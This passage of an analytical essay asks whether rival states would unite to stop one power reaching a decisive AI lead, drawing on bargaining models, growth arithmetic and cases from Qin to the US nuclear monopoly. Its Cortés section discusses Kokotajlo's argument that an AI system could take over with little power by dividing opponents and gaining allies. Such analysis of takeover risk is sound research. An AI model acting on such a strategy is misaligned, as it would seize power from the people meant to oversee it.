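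The speed of the change matters because a rising state can offer only what it controls now in exchange for peace. Suppose a leader and a coalition are disputing something worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting a war. The coalition has a 55% chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 units to it. To prevent the war, the leader can offer at most this year's unit. Next year the coalition will get only what its remaining strength can secure.

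If the coalition's chance of winning falls to 54% over the year, a war next year would be worth 0.54 × 9 − 1 = 3.86 units. With this year's unit, waiting brings 4.86, which is more than the 4.5 the coalition would get by fighting now, so it prefers to wait. But if its chance falls to 10%, it would lose more than it gained by fighting next year. It could then count on only this year's 1 unit, so it does better to fight now. The dividing line in this example is 50%. Both sides would still prefer an even split of 5 units each, since a war now is worth 4.5 to the coalition and only 3.5 to the leader. They fight because the leader cannot bind itself to hand over the coalition's share in later years.

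*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies preventive war and the other commitment problems Fearon described, including surprise attack and disputes over assets that affect future strength. In each case, power shifts too far and too fast for either side to offer enough compensation. Applied to AI, the argument suggests that rivals would feel the most pressure to act just before an expected jump in the leader's capabilities. The LessWrong essay concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

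But rivals may also decide not to act. If a war did 5 units of damage to the coalition, fighting now would be worth only half a unit to it, less than the 1 unit it could get by waiting. It would give in even though it expected to have no bargaining power afterwards. A leader's nuclear weapons could do this much damage, so its rivals might not attack even at their last good chance, because war would ruin them.

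Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in work introduced by Political Violence at a Glance, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, their threat of preventive war may deter it. If it can be hidden, a state may hope to complete it before rivals can respond, and they may attack on suspicion alone. The possibility of secret AI programmes could therefore make war more likely even for a country that has no such programme but cannot prove it.

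Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection applies to a strike on a leader's data centres. If the leader rebuilds and keeps growing faster than everyone else, the coalition will soon face the same choice again, so the strike has to slow the leader's growth as well as reduce its present strength.

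A leader may also win without a war. In another paper, Fearon studied bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small transfer changes the odds of victory only gradually, the states avoid war through a series of concessions. These usually end in a stable division when attacking has little advantage, but when small gains greatly improve the odds, the weaker state gradually loses nearly everything. An AI leader could similarly demand some chips, then a data centre, then control over a rival's laboratories. Each demand might be too small to fight over and would leave the rival less able to refuse the next.

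### How long a coalition has

A worked example puts size and speed together. It is an illustration and its numbers are not estimates for any real country. The leader has 45 units of strength and its two rivals have 30 and 25. The rivals' combined 55 units are enough to stop the leader if they cooperate perfectly, but the leader is growing faster. With cooperation efficiency c, the coalition can use 55c units, and the leader catches up with it after

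t = ln(55c/45) / (g − h)

years, where g and h are the continuous growth rates of the leader and the rivals, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader grows by 4% a year and the rivals by 2%, much like ordinary economies. With c at 1, the logarithm is about 0.20 and the difference in growth is 0.02, so the coalition has about ten years. If the leader instead doubles its strength every year while the rivals double theirs every two years, the difference in continuous growth rates is 0.35, and the same coalition has about seven months.

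| Cooperation efficiency (c) | Usable strength of the coalition | Time left if the leader grows 4% a year and the rivals 2% | Time left if the leader doubles every year and the rivals every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 55.0 | 10 years | 7 months |
| 0.95 | 52.3 | 7.5 years | 5 months |
| 0.90 | 49.5 | 4.8 years | 3.3 months |
| 0.85 | 46.8 | 1.9 years | 6 weeks |
| 0.80 | 44.0 | None | None |

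If c is below about 0.82, the coalition has already lost, whatever the growth rates. This is the same figure as before because a leader with 45 of the 100 units is exactly at Fiammenghi's upper threshold.

Ten years is long enough to negotiate a treaty, build weapons and change governments, but seven months might not be enough to agree on who commands the coalition. The rivals must also notice the lead and start cooperating before time runs out. If they take a year to organise, they succeed comfortably in the slow case and fail in the fast one, even though the starting strengths are the same in both.

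Fiammenghi's curve does not include time, but the same arithmetic adds it. A leader whose share rises from one-third to 45% spends about 25 years in the dangerous middle range at the slow growth rates, but only about 17 months at the fast ones.

A successful attack also gains the coalition less time when growth is fast. If the coalition destroys a fifth of the leader's strength without loss to itself, and neither side's growth rate changes, the attack adds about eleven years to the time available in the slow case and about eight months in the fast one.

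### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

People often describe the lead in AI as a number of months, but a coalition's chances depend on the difference in capability. If the leader's capability multiplies by G every year and a follower reaches each level τ years later, the leader is always ahead by a factor of

gap = G^τ.

If capability grows 8-fold a year, a leader four months ahead is 8^(1/3) = 2 times as capable as the follower. With 1,000-fold growth, the same four-month lead makes it 10 times as capable. This is Kokotajlo's argument about short leads in a fast takeoff, expressed as a formula.

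With perfect cooperation, two equal followers could match the leader in the slower case, but it would take ten in the faster one. At an efficiency of 0.8, the numbers rise to three and thirteen. To keep up at 1,000-fold growth, a coalition of two would have to cut its lag from four months to about five weeks. Researchers have tried to measure the lags between AI developers, but the same lag can mean a small or an overwhelming gap depending on how fast the frontier is moving.

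Like Kokotajlo's argument, the formula assumes that copying doesn't speed up along with research. If a country has to build a power station before it can train a new model, the lag may even lengthen.

### Diffusion and the limits of counting strength

The worked example leaves out diffusion, the spread of the leader's discoveries to its rivals through publication, spying, trade or the movement of staff. Diffusion can do more than lengthen the coalition's time. Suppose each rival grows at its own rate plus an extra amount from copying, equal to d times its proportional distance behind the leader. Its total growth rate is then h + d(x − 1), where x is the leader's strength divided by the rival's. The gap stops widening when the rival grows as fast as the leader, which happens when

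x = 1 + (g − h)/d.

In the fast case, g − h is 0.35. If d is also 0.35, each rival settles at half of the leader's strength. The leader starts at 1.5 and 1.8 times the strength of its two rivals and approaches twice the strength of each, but it never overtakes the pair as long as they cooperate perfectly, so the seven-month deadline disappears. At an efficiency of 0.9, d would have to be about 0.43, because each rival must stay closer to the leader to make up for the waste.

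The calculation assumes that a rival far behind the leader has more to copy and can use it, which Bostrom doubted. Diffusion can rescue a coalition, but the leader could reduce d by guarding its models and no longer publishing.

Capability also doesn't translate directly into power. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, 51 units of strength always beat 49, but real wars are less predictable. Conflict models often give the leader's chance of winning as x^m/(x^m + 1), where x is the leader's strength divided by the coalition's and m measures how much an advantage in strength matters. If the leader is twice as strong, its chance of winning is 59% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 97% when m is 5. The same gap could therefore leave the coalition with a 41% chance of winning or a 3% chance.

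In AI, m could vary by type of conflict. An advantage in finding software flaws might decide a contest between computer networks within hours. In a land war, it might matter little until the leader had designed new weapons, built factories to make them and trained soldiers to use them. If these steps took two years, rivals that could not interfere with the leader's research would still have two years to attack its factories or copy its designs.

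Adding up the members' strength, as these models do, can also overstate a coalition's power. Ten AI systems that each solve easy problems may never solve a hard problem that a single better system can, so ten followers that each have a tenth of the leader's capability may together fall well short of matching it. But a coalition that only wants to avoid conquest does not need to match the leader. A few submarines with nuclear missiles could deter an attack, even by a leader with most of the world's computing power, unless the leader's AI could find the submarines first.

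## Studies of many state systems

Formal models can identify the point at which a coalition becomes too weak to win, but not whether real states unite before then. Two groups of scholars have checked the historical record. In modern Europe, great powers often allied against a dominant land power, but much less often against a dominant sea power. In older systems elsewhere, one state often came to control most of the others, even when some resisted.

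### Alliances against the strongest army

Jack Levy and William Thompson published their first test in the journal *Security Studies* in 2005. They examined Europe from 1495 to 1999 and asked when its great powers allied against the strongest land power among them. Venice, Milan, the Pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor formed a league in 1495 against France, which had just invaded Italy.

Balancing became likely once the leader held about one-third of the system's military capabilities, the threshold that Fiammenghi borrowed for his security curve. Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise the result in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, writing that states systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders.

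European governments tended to react once the leading state had a third of all capabilities, when a coalition of all the others would still have been twice as strong. This supports two conditions of the balancing objection, that rivals see the lead and that they feel threatened by it. It also suggests that a modest lead in AI would provoke no coalition.

The one-third figure is hard to apply to AI. Governments could roughly count an enemy's regiments and knew why the number mattered. Nobody knows whether the equivalent for AI would be a share of the world's chips, of its best researchers, or of the work AI systems do.

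Counting alliances also doesn't show whether they worked. Napoleon defeated several coalitions before one defeated him, and all of them count as balancing. Many alliances form when a war has begun or seems close, so a count can't easily separate those formed out of alarm at a state's strength from those formed in self-defence against its army. The rivals of a fast-moving AI leader would have to react to its strength alone.

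Five centuries also provide fewer independent tests than their length suggests. Dividing the years from 1495 to 1999 into five-year periods would give 101 observations, but many of them would cover the same wars and rivalries. Historians usually name about five serious attempts to dominate Europe: those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany's two in the twentieth century. A threshold based on so few attempts could easily be several percentage points too high or too low.

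### Alliances against the strongest navy

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (*International Security*, 2010), Levy and Thompson repeated the test for the leading sea power. Naval historians usually identify this power as Portugal in the sixteenth century, the Netherlands in the seventeenth, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States in the twentieth. As naval power became more concentrated, hostile coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

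There were exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain. But the general pattern at sea is the reverse of the one on land. Levy and Thompson conclude that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is not a puzzle for balance-of-power theory. They think the theory's predictions hold for Europe and perhaps for some other self-contained continental systems, but not for the global maritime system.

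Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A strong fleet can ruin a country's trade and seize its colonies, but it can't occupy the capital. Bismarck is said to have joked that he would send the police to arrest the British army if it landed in Germany.

David Blagden, a scholar of maritime strategy, argued in the same journal's correspondence pages in 2011 that the study gave too little weight to geography. Britain and the United States lay across water from the other great powers, which made it hard for them to invade anybody, whatever their intentions. Levy and Thompson can answer that Portugal and the Netherlands led at sea although both had land borders. That answer has limits, because the borders left both countries exposed. Spain's king took over Portugal in 1580, and France invaded the Netherlands in 1672 with England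 as its ally.

If other powers tolerated Britain because water separated them from it, an AI leader could expect less tolerance, since an ocean does little to stop software.

Blagden's second objection was that a count of alliances misses internal balancing. Before 1914 Germany built a battle fleet aimed at Britain, and such a count would not include the ships. Counting only alliances is defensible on practical grounds, because a treaty usually shows whom its members fear, while a government may build warships to protect its trade or to fight a different neighbour. But the omission is serious for AI, because a country would most likely respond to a leader by spending more on its own chips and models, which it could do for years without signing a treaty.

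A weaker navy can also make the sea dangerous for a stronger one without matching it, as navies have done with mines, torpedo boats and submarines. Blagden called this asymmetric denial. A state that can protect its coast cheaply has less need of allies, so this is consistent with Levy and Thompson's count of alliances, but it suggests that some states without allies were resisting the leader in other ways. Countries that harden their networks against an AI leader, or hide their missiles better, would be doing the same.

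Some alliances with the leading sea power were formed to oppose a threatening land power. Britain recruited Austria, Prussia and Russia against France, and the United States recruited western Europe against the Soviet Union. The land and sea results therefore partly reflect the same events, and sea powers attracted allies partly because those allies feared a land power's army.

### Which of the two an AI leader would resemble

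A leader that sells access to its AI looks much like a sea power. Its customers benefit, and it depends on foreign buyers, minerals and chip factories without needing to rule the places they are in. On Levy and Thompson's evidence, such a leader could build a very large lead without provoking much of a coalition. It might even gain allies among states that feared another power more. If the United States led, countries within reach of China's army and navy could decide that depending on American AI was the smaller danger, and if China led, it could attract countries that feared American power for the same reason.

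A government that used AI to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents would threaten their survival, as Napoleon's army did. The record of balancing on land is therefore the better guide to how they would react, even if that government were on the other side of the world.

The same leader could move from one position to the other. European powers could leave the strongest navy unopposed because it could not conquer them, and everyone would have noticed if Britain had raised an army of several million men. An AI company could turn from writing software for customers to designing weapons without any such visible change. Rivals that had treated the leader as a trading power would then find out late that it had become a military threat, after years of building no coalition and letting their industries come to depend on it.

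Levy and Thompson's claim about sea powers' aims also applies only to their dealings with other great powers. Britain left Europe's great powers intact while it conquered most of India. A trading leader may be dangerous only to countries that could not hurt it badly in a war. If AI made one country far stronger than all the rest, today's other great powers might be as vulnerable to it as India was to Britain.

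### Seven systems outside modern Europe

Earlier scholars built balance-of-power theory from European history, so European history could not show that it was true everywhere. Levy and Thompson (2007) described the European and global systems as products of distinctive arrangements that probably do not generalise to other systems. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and seven colleagues, 2007), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examined some of those other systems. The fuller case studies are in a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

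The book defines hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. A system counts as mainly hierarchical, rather than anarchic, when a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. The Roman system counts as hierarchical, although the Parthian Empire and many German tribes remained outside Rome's control.

The definition of balancing covers only actions meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system. By this definition, a king who joined Assyria to defeat a dangerous local enemy was bandwagoning, even if the enemy frightened him more than Assyria did. Under Walt's theory, the same alliance could count as balancing.

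Two of the book's eight case studies concern the rise of Rome, so the table has seven rows.

| System and period | Resistance to the strongest power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Smaller kingdoms formed coalitions against Assyria, and Babylonia repeatedly rebelled | Assyria dominated the region until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it late in the period |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | An alliance of Greek cities fought the Persian invasion; other cities sided with Persia or stayed out | Persia failed to conquer Greece but remained the larger power |
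| Mediterranean during Rome's rise, including the crisis of about 201–200 BCE | Several Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon and the Seleucid Empire | Rome defeated both and came to rule the Mediterranean |
| India, about 600–232 BCE | Rival kingdoms and confederacies of republics fought the kingdom of Magadha | Magadha's Mauryan dynasty ruled most of the subcontinent |
| Ancient China, to 221 BCE | Rival states formed alliances that did not last | Qin conquered all the others |
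| The Americas, 1400–1800 CE | Some peoples, including the Tlaxcalans, stayed outside the Aztec Empire | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain overthrew them with local help |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 CE | Most of China's neighbours did not combine against it | China stood at the head of a long-lasting hierarchy |

Only the Greeks' war with Persia clearly ended without one power dominating the whole system, and even that result was narrow. The victors' monument at Delphi lists 31 of Greece's several hundred cities. Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony". This pattern also weakens Levy and Thompson's suggestion that balancing might work in other self-contained continental systems, because ancient China and India were such systems.

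Many of the losers did try to balance. Motin (2024) studied three older systems with three main powers each and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. The systems were the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century CE, and the rival Chinese dynasties of the sixth century. But both Chinese systems ended with a single conqueror. Northern Zhou and Chen both attacked Northern Qi, and Zhou annexed it in 577. Chen had helped destroy the state that kept Zhou busy, and the Sui dynasty, which replaced Zhou, conquered Chen in 589.

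In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, Nexon distinguished theories of why states balance from theories of why power ends up evenly distributed. He judged that the evidence counts against treating an even distribution as the normal condition of international relations. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he wrote that a weaker form of the theory might survive if it kept Waltz's account of what states do but dropped his prediction about the outcome. The balancing objection to an AI singleton needs both the account and the prediction.

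### What decided between balance and hegemony

Kaufman and colleagues sort the possible causes into those that help a balance survive and those that help one state dominate. Free-riding belongs to the second group, and ambitious rulers have made it worse by bribing some opponents to stay out of the fighting and dealing with the rest one at a time. Dividing opponents also worked inside a state or an alliance. According to Buddhist tradition, the king of Magadha sent a minister to stir up quarrels among the Vajjians, a confederacy of republics, and conquered them once they no longer trusted each other.

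States also had trouble knowing whom to oppose. The Greek states that turned to Rome were sensibly balancing against two powerful kings nearby, but they brought in the power that later ruled them. When several actors could become dominant, helping one against another may create the hegemon that everyone wanted to avoid. Governments that support one AI developer because they fear another would run this risk.

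Waltz expects threatened states to copy whatever makes the leader strong. But they tend to copy late, because reforms that strengthen a state take something away from powerful people within it, such as nobles who command their own troops, and these people resist. A country could obtain an AI leader's methods and still fall behind because its ministries, professions or unions refused to reorganise their work to use them.

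A conqueror also has to govern what it takes. Each victory weakens it if the new provinces cost more to hold than they yield, but if they yield more, the surplus can fund the next conquest. In the eighth century BCE, Assyria's king Tiglath-Pileser III turned many client kingdoms into provinces under his own governors, and the empire grew much larger in the following century. Kaufman and colleagues add that rulers can control more territory when people and messages travel faster, and that conquered people with a strong local identity are more likely to rebel. AI systems that could run a tax office, monitor communications and replace striking workers would reduce the cost of ruling unwilling people. That cost has been one of the main limits on empires, even when no coalition had formed.

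Outside powers also helped preserve Europe's balance. The historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that new powers on the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered it and opposed the strongest state at its centre. An AI contest would already involve every country, so no outside power could join to oppose the leader. New strength would have to come from a country or company that had not mattered before. A newcomer may also conquer the existing states, as Rome did in the Greek world and Spain did in much of the Americas.

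Geography, which Blagden stressed, had no consistent effect across these cases. The Aegean and the Hellespont hindered Persia's invasion of Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. Whether water protected a state depended on its attackers' ships and organisation.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

The seven systems are not a random sample, and they probably make hegemony look more common than it was. Scholars who choose the rise of Rome as a case already know how it ended. Systems that produced great empires are famous and left plentiful records, while a region where small states checked each other for centuries may attract less attention. Europe alone is not a fairer sample. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* argues that scholars should not treat European history as the norm and ancient China as the exception.

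Even a random sample of seven systems would give only a rough estimate of how often systems end in hegemony. If six of the seven did, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 42% to more than 99%. The cases also overlap, since Persia's empire took in the lands that Assyria had ruled, and Rome absorbed the Greek cities that had once resisted Persia.

The result also depends on when the period studied ends. China's rival states coexisted for several centuries before Qin conquered them, so a scholar writing in 300 BCE could have cited China as proof that balances last. A study of the ancient Middle East that ended in 640 BCE would include Assyria's triumph but miss its destruction by a coalition within the next thirty years.

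A hegemon in these studies can fall far short of a singleton. Assyria, the last case, dominated its system but still had enemies able to destroy it. Counting such empires as successes for the leader makes the balancing objection look weaker than it is. But a singleton might never fall, so centuries of successful balancing would matter little if the coalition then failed once to prevent one.

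## Five historical cases

Single cases can show where a particular coalition went wrong, which counts of alliances and empires cannot. A coalition defeated France in 1814, while Qin conquered every state that opposed it. In Mexico, the strongest power's neighbours defeated it with the help of newcomers, who then ruled them all. The United States had a commanding lead from 1945 to 1949 and again after 1991, but did not conquer the other great powers either time.

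### Napoleonic France

Revolutionary France went to war with Austria in 1792, and Europe's other powers fought it, with short breaks, until 1815. Historians usually count seven coalitions, and the first five lost or fell apart.

| Coalition | Main members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, and Austria in 1797 |
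| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew; Austria lost at Marengo and Hohenlinden; Britain made peace |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Austria made peace after Ulm and Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Prussia lost at Jena, and Russia at Friedland |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Austria lost at Wagram |
| Sixth, 1812–14 | Russia, Britain, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
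| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | Napoleon returned and lost at Waterloo |

Scholars disagree about what the failures mean. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996, drawing on the historian Paul Schroeder, that Napoleon's opponents had enough combined strength to stop him but did not balance against him until he had lost an army in Russia. Napoleon rewarded states that stayed out and made credible threats against the rest, so many states stayed out or joined him. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that Rosecrance and Lo mistake the results of defeat for free choices. Russia made peace in 1807 because it had just lost at Friedland. Spain changed sides after France gave it a choice that Whiteneck sums up as "join or die". By his count, five of the seven states he examined fought against France before giving in.

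His argument is weaker for the German states. Prussia stayed neutral for ten years after 1795, and after Austerlitz it accepted Hanover from Napoleon, though the territory belonged to Britain's king. Bavaria joined France before Austerlitz and gained territory and a royal title for its ruler. Austria fits neither side's account neatly, because it balanced against France in some years and sided with it in others. It fought in five of the first six coalitions, but in between it married an archduchess to Napoleon and sent about 30,000 men to help him invade Russia.

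Whiteneck attributes these reversals to Britain's actions. He ranks the possible outcomes for a continental power such as Austria from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Austria's choice | If France offers rewards | If France threatens punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, without active British support | 3 | 2 |
| Join a coalition, without active British support | 4 | 1 |
| Stay out, with active British support | 3 | 1 |
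| Join a coalition, with active British support | 2 | 4 |

In Whiteneck's rankings, France always does better by threatening, so Austria faces a threat whatever Britain does. Austria then stays out when Britain is inactive and joins the coalition when Britain sends money and troops. The rankings fit the history partly because Whiteneck chose them knowing what had happened. They also imply, though he does not stress it, that even with British support Austria would prefer to stay out if France offered rewards instead of threats. Napoleon's habit of making threats helped create the coalitions against him, and a more patient conqueror might have faced fewer.

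Several things had changed by 1813. Napoleon had taken more than half a million men into Russia and lost most of them. A British army was fighting in Spain, which showed potential allies that Britain would do more than blockade ports and pay others to fight. Prussia had reformed its army after Jena. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised 150,000 men and agreed not to make a separate peace. Earlier coalitions had usually ended when a member did so.

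Napoleon's rivals saw his lead, and most felt threatened by it. From the start, they had the combined strength to beat him, but they did not hold together until the sixth attempt. They still acted in time because he never conquered Britain or Russia, so each failed coalition left at least one power able to start another.

### Qin and the six states

Qin's rivals had more than a century to form an effective alliance. In the mid-fourth century BCE, Qin was one of seven large states in China, and its eastern neighbours thought it backward. From 356 BCE its minister Shang Yang reorganised the state for war. He tied rank to success in battle, registered the population, and taxed and conscripted households directly. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), attributes Qin's victory to such reforms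 and to diplomacy that divided its opponents, helped by bribery and deception.

People at the time called an alliance against Qin "vertical", because it joined states that ran from north to south, and an alliance between Qin and one of those states against the others "horizontal", because Qin lay to the west. In 318 BCE five states attacked Qin together and lost. A few years later, according to the historian Sima Qian, the Qin minister Zhang Yi promised the southern state of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was about 400 metres) if it broke with its ally Qi. Chu did so, and Zhang Yi then claimed he had offered only six. Chu attacked Qin in anger and suffered a heavy defeat. Sima Qian wrote two centuries later and liked dramatic stories, so the numbers may be invented, but Chu's quarrel with Qi and its defeat are well attested.

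Some of the coalitions worked. Between 298 and 296 BCE, Qi, Han and Wei broke through the pass protecting Qin's heartland and forced Qin to give back land. Five states defeated a Qin army in 247 BCE, only 26 years before Qin unified China. Neither coalition followed up its victory, because the members wanted territory from each other as well as safety from Qin.

The rivals' most damaging mistake was crippling Qi, the state best able to help them later against Qin. In 286 BCE Qi annexed the state of Song, which made it look more dangerous than Qin. Two years later a coalition that included Qin overran nearly all of Qi. Qi eventually recovered its cities but never again matched Qin. In attacking Qi, the rivals were balancing against a threatening power, as the theory predicts.

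Qin then adopted a policy of befriending distant states while attacking near ones. In 260 BCE it destroyed the main army of Zhao, its strongest remaining opponent, after Qi had refused Zhao's request for grain. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi, in that order. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, then surrendered almost without resistance. Sima Qian reports that Qi's chief minister had been taking Qin's gold.

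The coalition failed mainly because its members did not stay united. At the decisive moment in the 280s they also failed to recognise which power was more dangerous, and Qi apparently did not feel threatened even when it should have. The rivals were strong enough to resist Qin until quite late, but probably not by the last decade, when Qin could fight them one at a time.

### Cortés and the enemies of the Mexica

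In Mexico a balancing coalition held together and won, and its members lost their independence as a result. The strongest power in the region in 1519 was the empire of the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, usually called the Aztecs in English. Hernán Cortés landed that April with about 500 men. Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August 1521, after a siege that lasted 75 days, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*.

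In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used this conquest to argue that an AI system would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His other examples were Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand. He concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer large regions with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies', even though it may know little about the place it is invading and be fighting among itself. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and he took its survivors into his own army.

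Historians have corrected the popular story that a few hundred Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. Reséndez (2021), in *500 years after Aztec rule, Mexico confronts a complicated anniversary*, describes a war among shifting coalitions of city-states, in which the Spaniards may have been one or two percent of the forces. The historian Matthew Restall goes further, viewing the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives", according to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Kokotajlo's essay does mention Cortés's native allies, and puts their number at between 80,000 and 200,000 at the final siege. But if they did most of the fighting, Cortés's technology and cunning explain less of the victory, and the allies' reasons for joining him matter more.

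The most important ally was Tlaxcala. In Kokotajlo's account, it was a city thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and it joined Cortés after they had driven him out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520. The archaeologist David Carballo disagrees in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), where he describes Tlaxcala as an independent state that had resisted the empire for decades, fought the Spaniards when they arrived in September 1519, and then allied with them. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, Tlaxcala added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to the roughly 500 Spaniards, and probably saw them as one more force that could serve its own aims.

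That was a reasonable guess from local experience. Dominant cities in the region taxed their subjects but did not try to run their politics, religion or economies. The Tlaxcalans expected similar indirect rule from whoever won, and did not know that Spain was building an empire of direct control. They misjudged Spanish aims after the war more than Spanish military strength.

The Tlaxcalans also had a chance to switch sides. More than half of the Spanish force may have died in the retreat of 1520, and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. The Mexica sent envoys to propose an alliance against the Spanish. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. The coalition failed to form even when the Spanish were at their weakest, because Tlaxcala feared its old enemy, the Mexica, more than it feared them.

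Commenting on the copy of the essay cross-posted from AI Impacts, Matthew Barnett argued that disease explains the Spanish conquests in the Americas better than technology or strategy. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and it killed perhaps 40% of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss would have left the Native Americans far more numerous than the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that loses so many people can no longer organise itself, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

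The timing of the smallpox epidemic supports each of them on a different point. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Tlaxcala had made its alliance, so disease cannot explain why the coalition formed. It struck Tenochtitlan before the siege, so it may explain much of the victory. Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease, but he captured ports and did not try to rule empires. The sample also leaves out failures. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

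The talk offers a better model than the essay's small force with an advantage. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which the conqueror persuades people to obey and each victory brings allies for the next battle. If this is right, a leader grows stronger as it wins and may never face all its potential opponents at once. A reader asked why, then, nobody has ever conquered the whole world. Those who replied cited the difficulty of communicating over long distances and keeping a large empire loyal, and one commenter estimated that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people.

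Spain rewarded its helpers. The Los Angeles Times' *500 years later, Mexico recalls but doesn’t celebrate Spanish conquest* (2021) mentions exemptions from some royal taxes, and Tlaxcala bargained for partial self-government through the rest of the sixteenth century, though these privileges depended on Spain's permission.

All five conditions of the balancing objection held against the Mexica, but the first two failed against Spain. Tlaxcala had fought the Spaniards and knew their weapons, but it did not see them as future rulers. It felt threatened by its neighbors, the Mexica.

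### The American nuclear monopoly

Every government knew about America's lead in atomic weapons after August 1945, but few people knew how small its arsenal was. The American government later declassified the figures.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could do. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the country kept its bombs unassembled until 1948, and that 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all based at Roswell, New Mexico. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or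 stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

For most of this period, then, the United States' lead probably did not meet the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The country had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Stalin could have retaliated without an atomic bomb by using the Soviet army in central Europe to occupy the countries America most wanted to protect. He was confident enough to blockade West Berlin in June 1948, before he had atomic weapons.

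Some Americans did want to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a realistic United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week, and the Air Force suspended him. A strike during the monopoly would have needed targets, and American intelligence knew little about where Soviet scientists were working.

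The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, failed partly because the two sides disagreed about what should happen first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspection was working, while the Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed before inspection was settled. Under either order, one side would have had to trust the other in the meantime, which is the commitment problem that Fearon later described. The United Nations commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

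Meanwhile Stalin was balancing internally. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a committee to build a bomb, with almost no limit on resources. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos had supplied a description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved them one or two years. They spent the rest of the time finding uranium and building reactors, which stolen documents could not provide. Three weeks after the test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

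The American arsenal more than tripled in the last year of the nuclear monopoly. America therefore had a large arsenal and no nuclear opponent for only about a year, too short a time for a cautious government to change its mind about preventive war. A leader whose arsenal had grown ten times faster would have had a harder decision.

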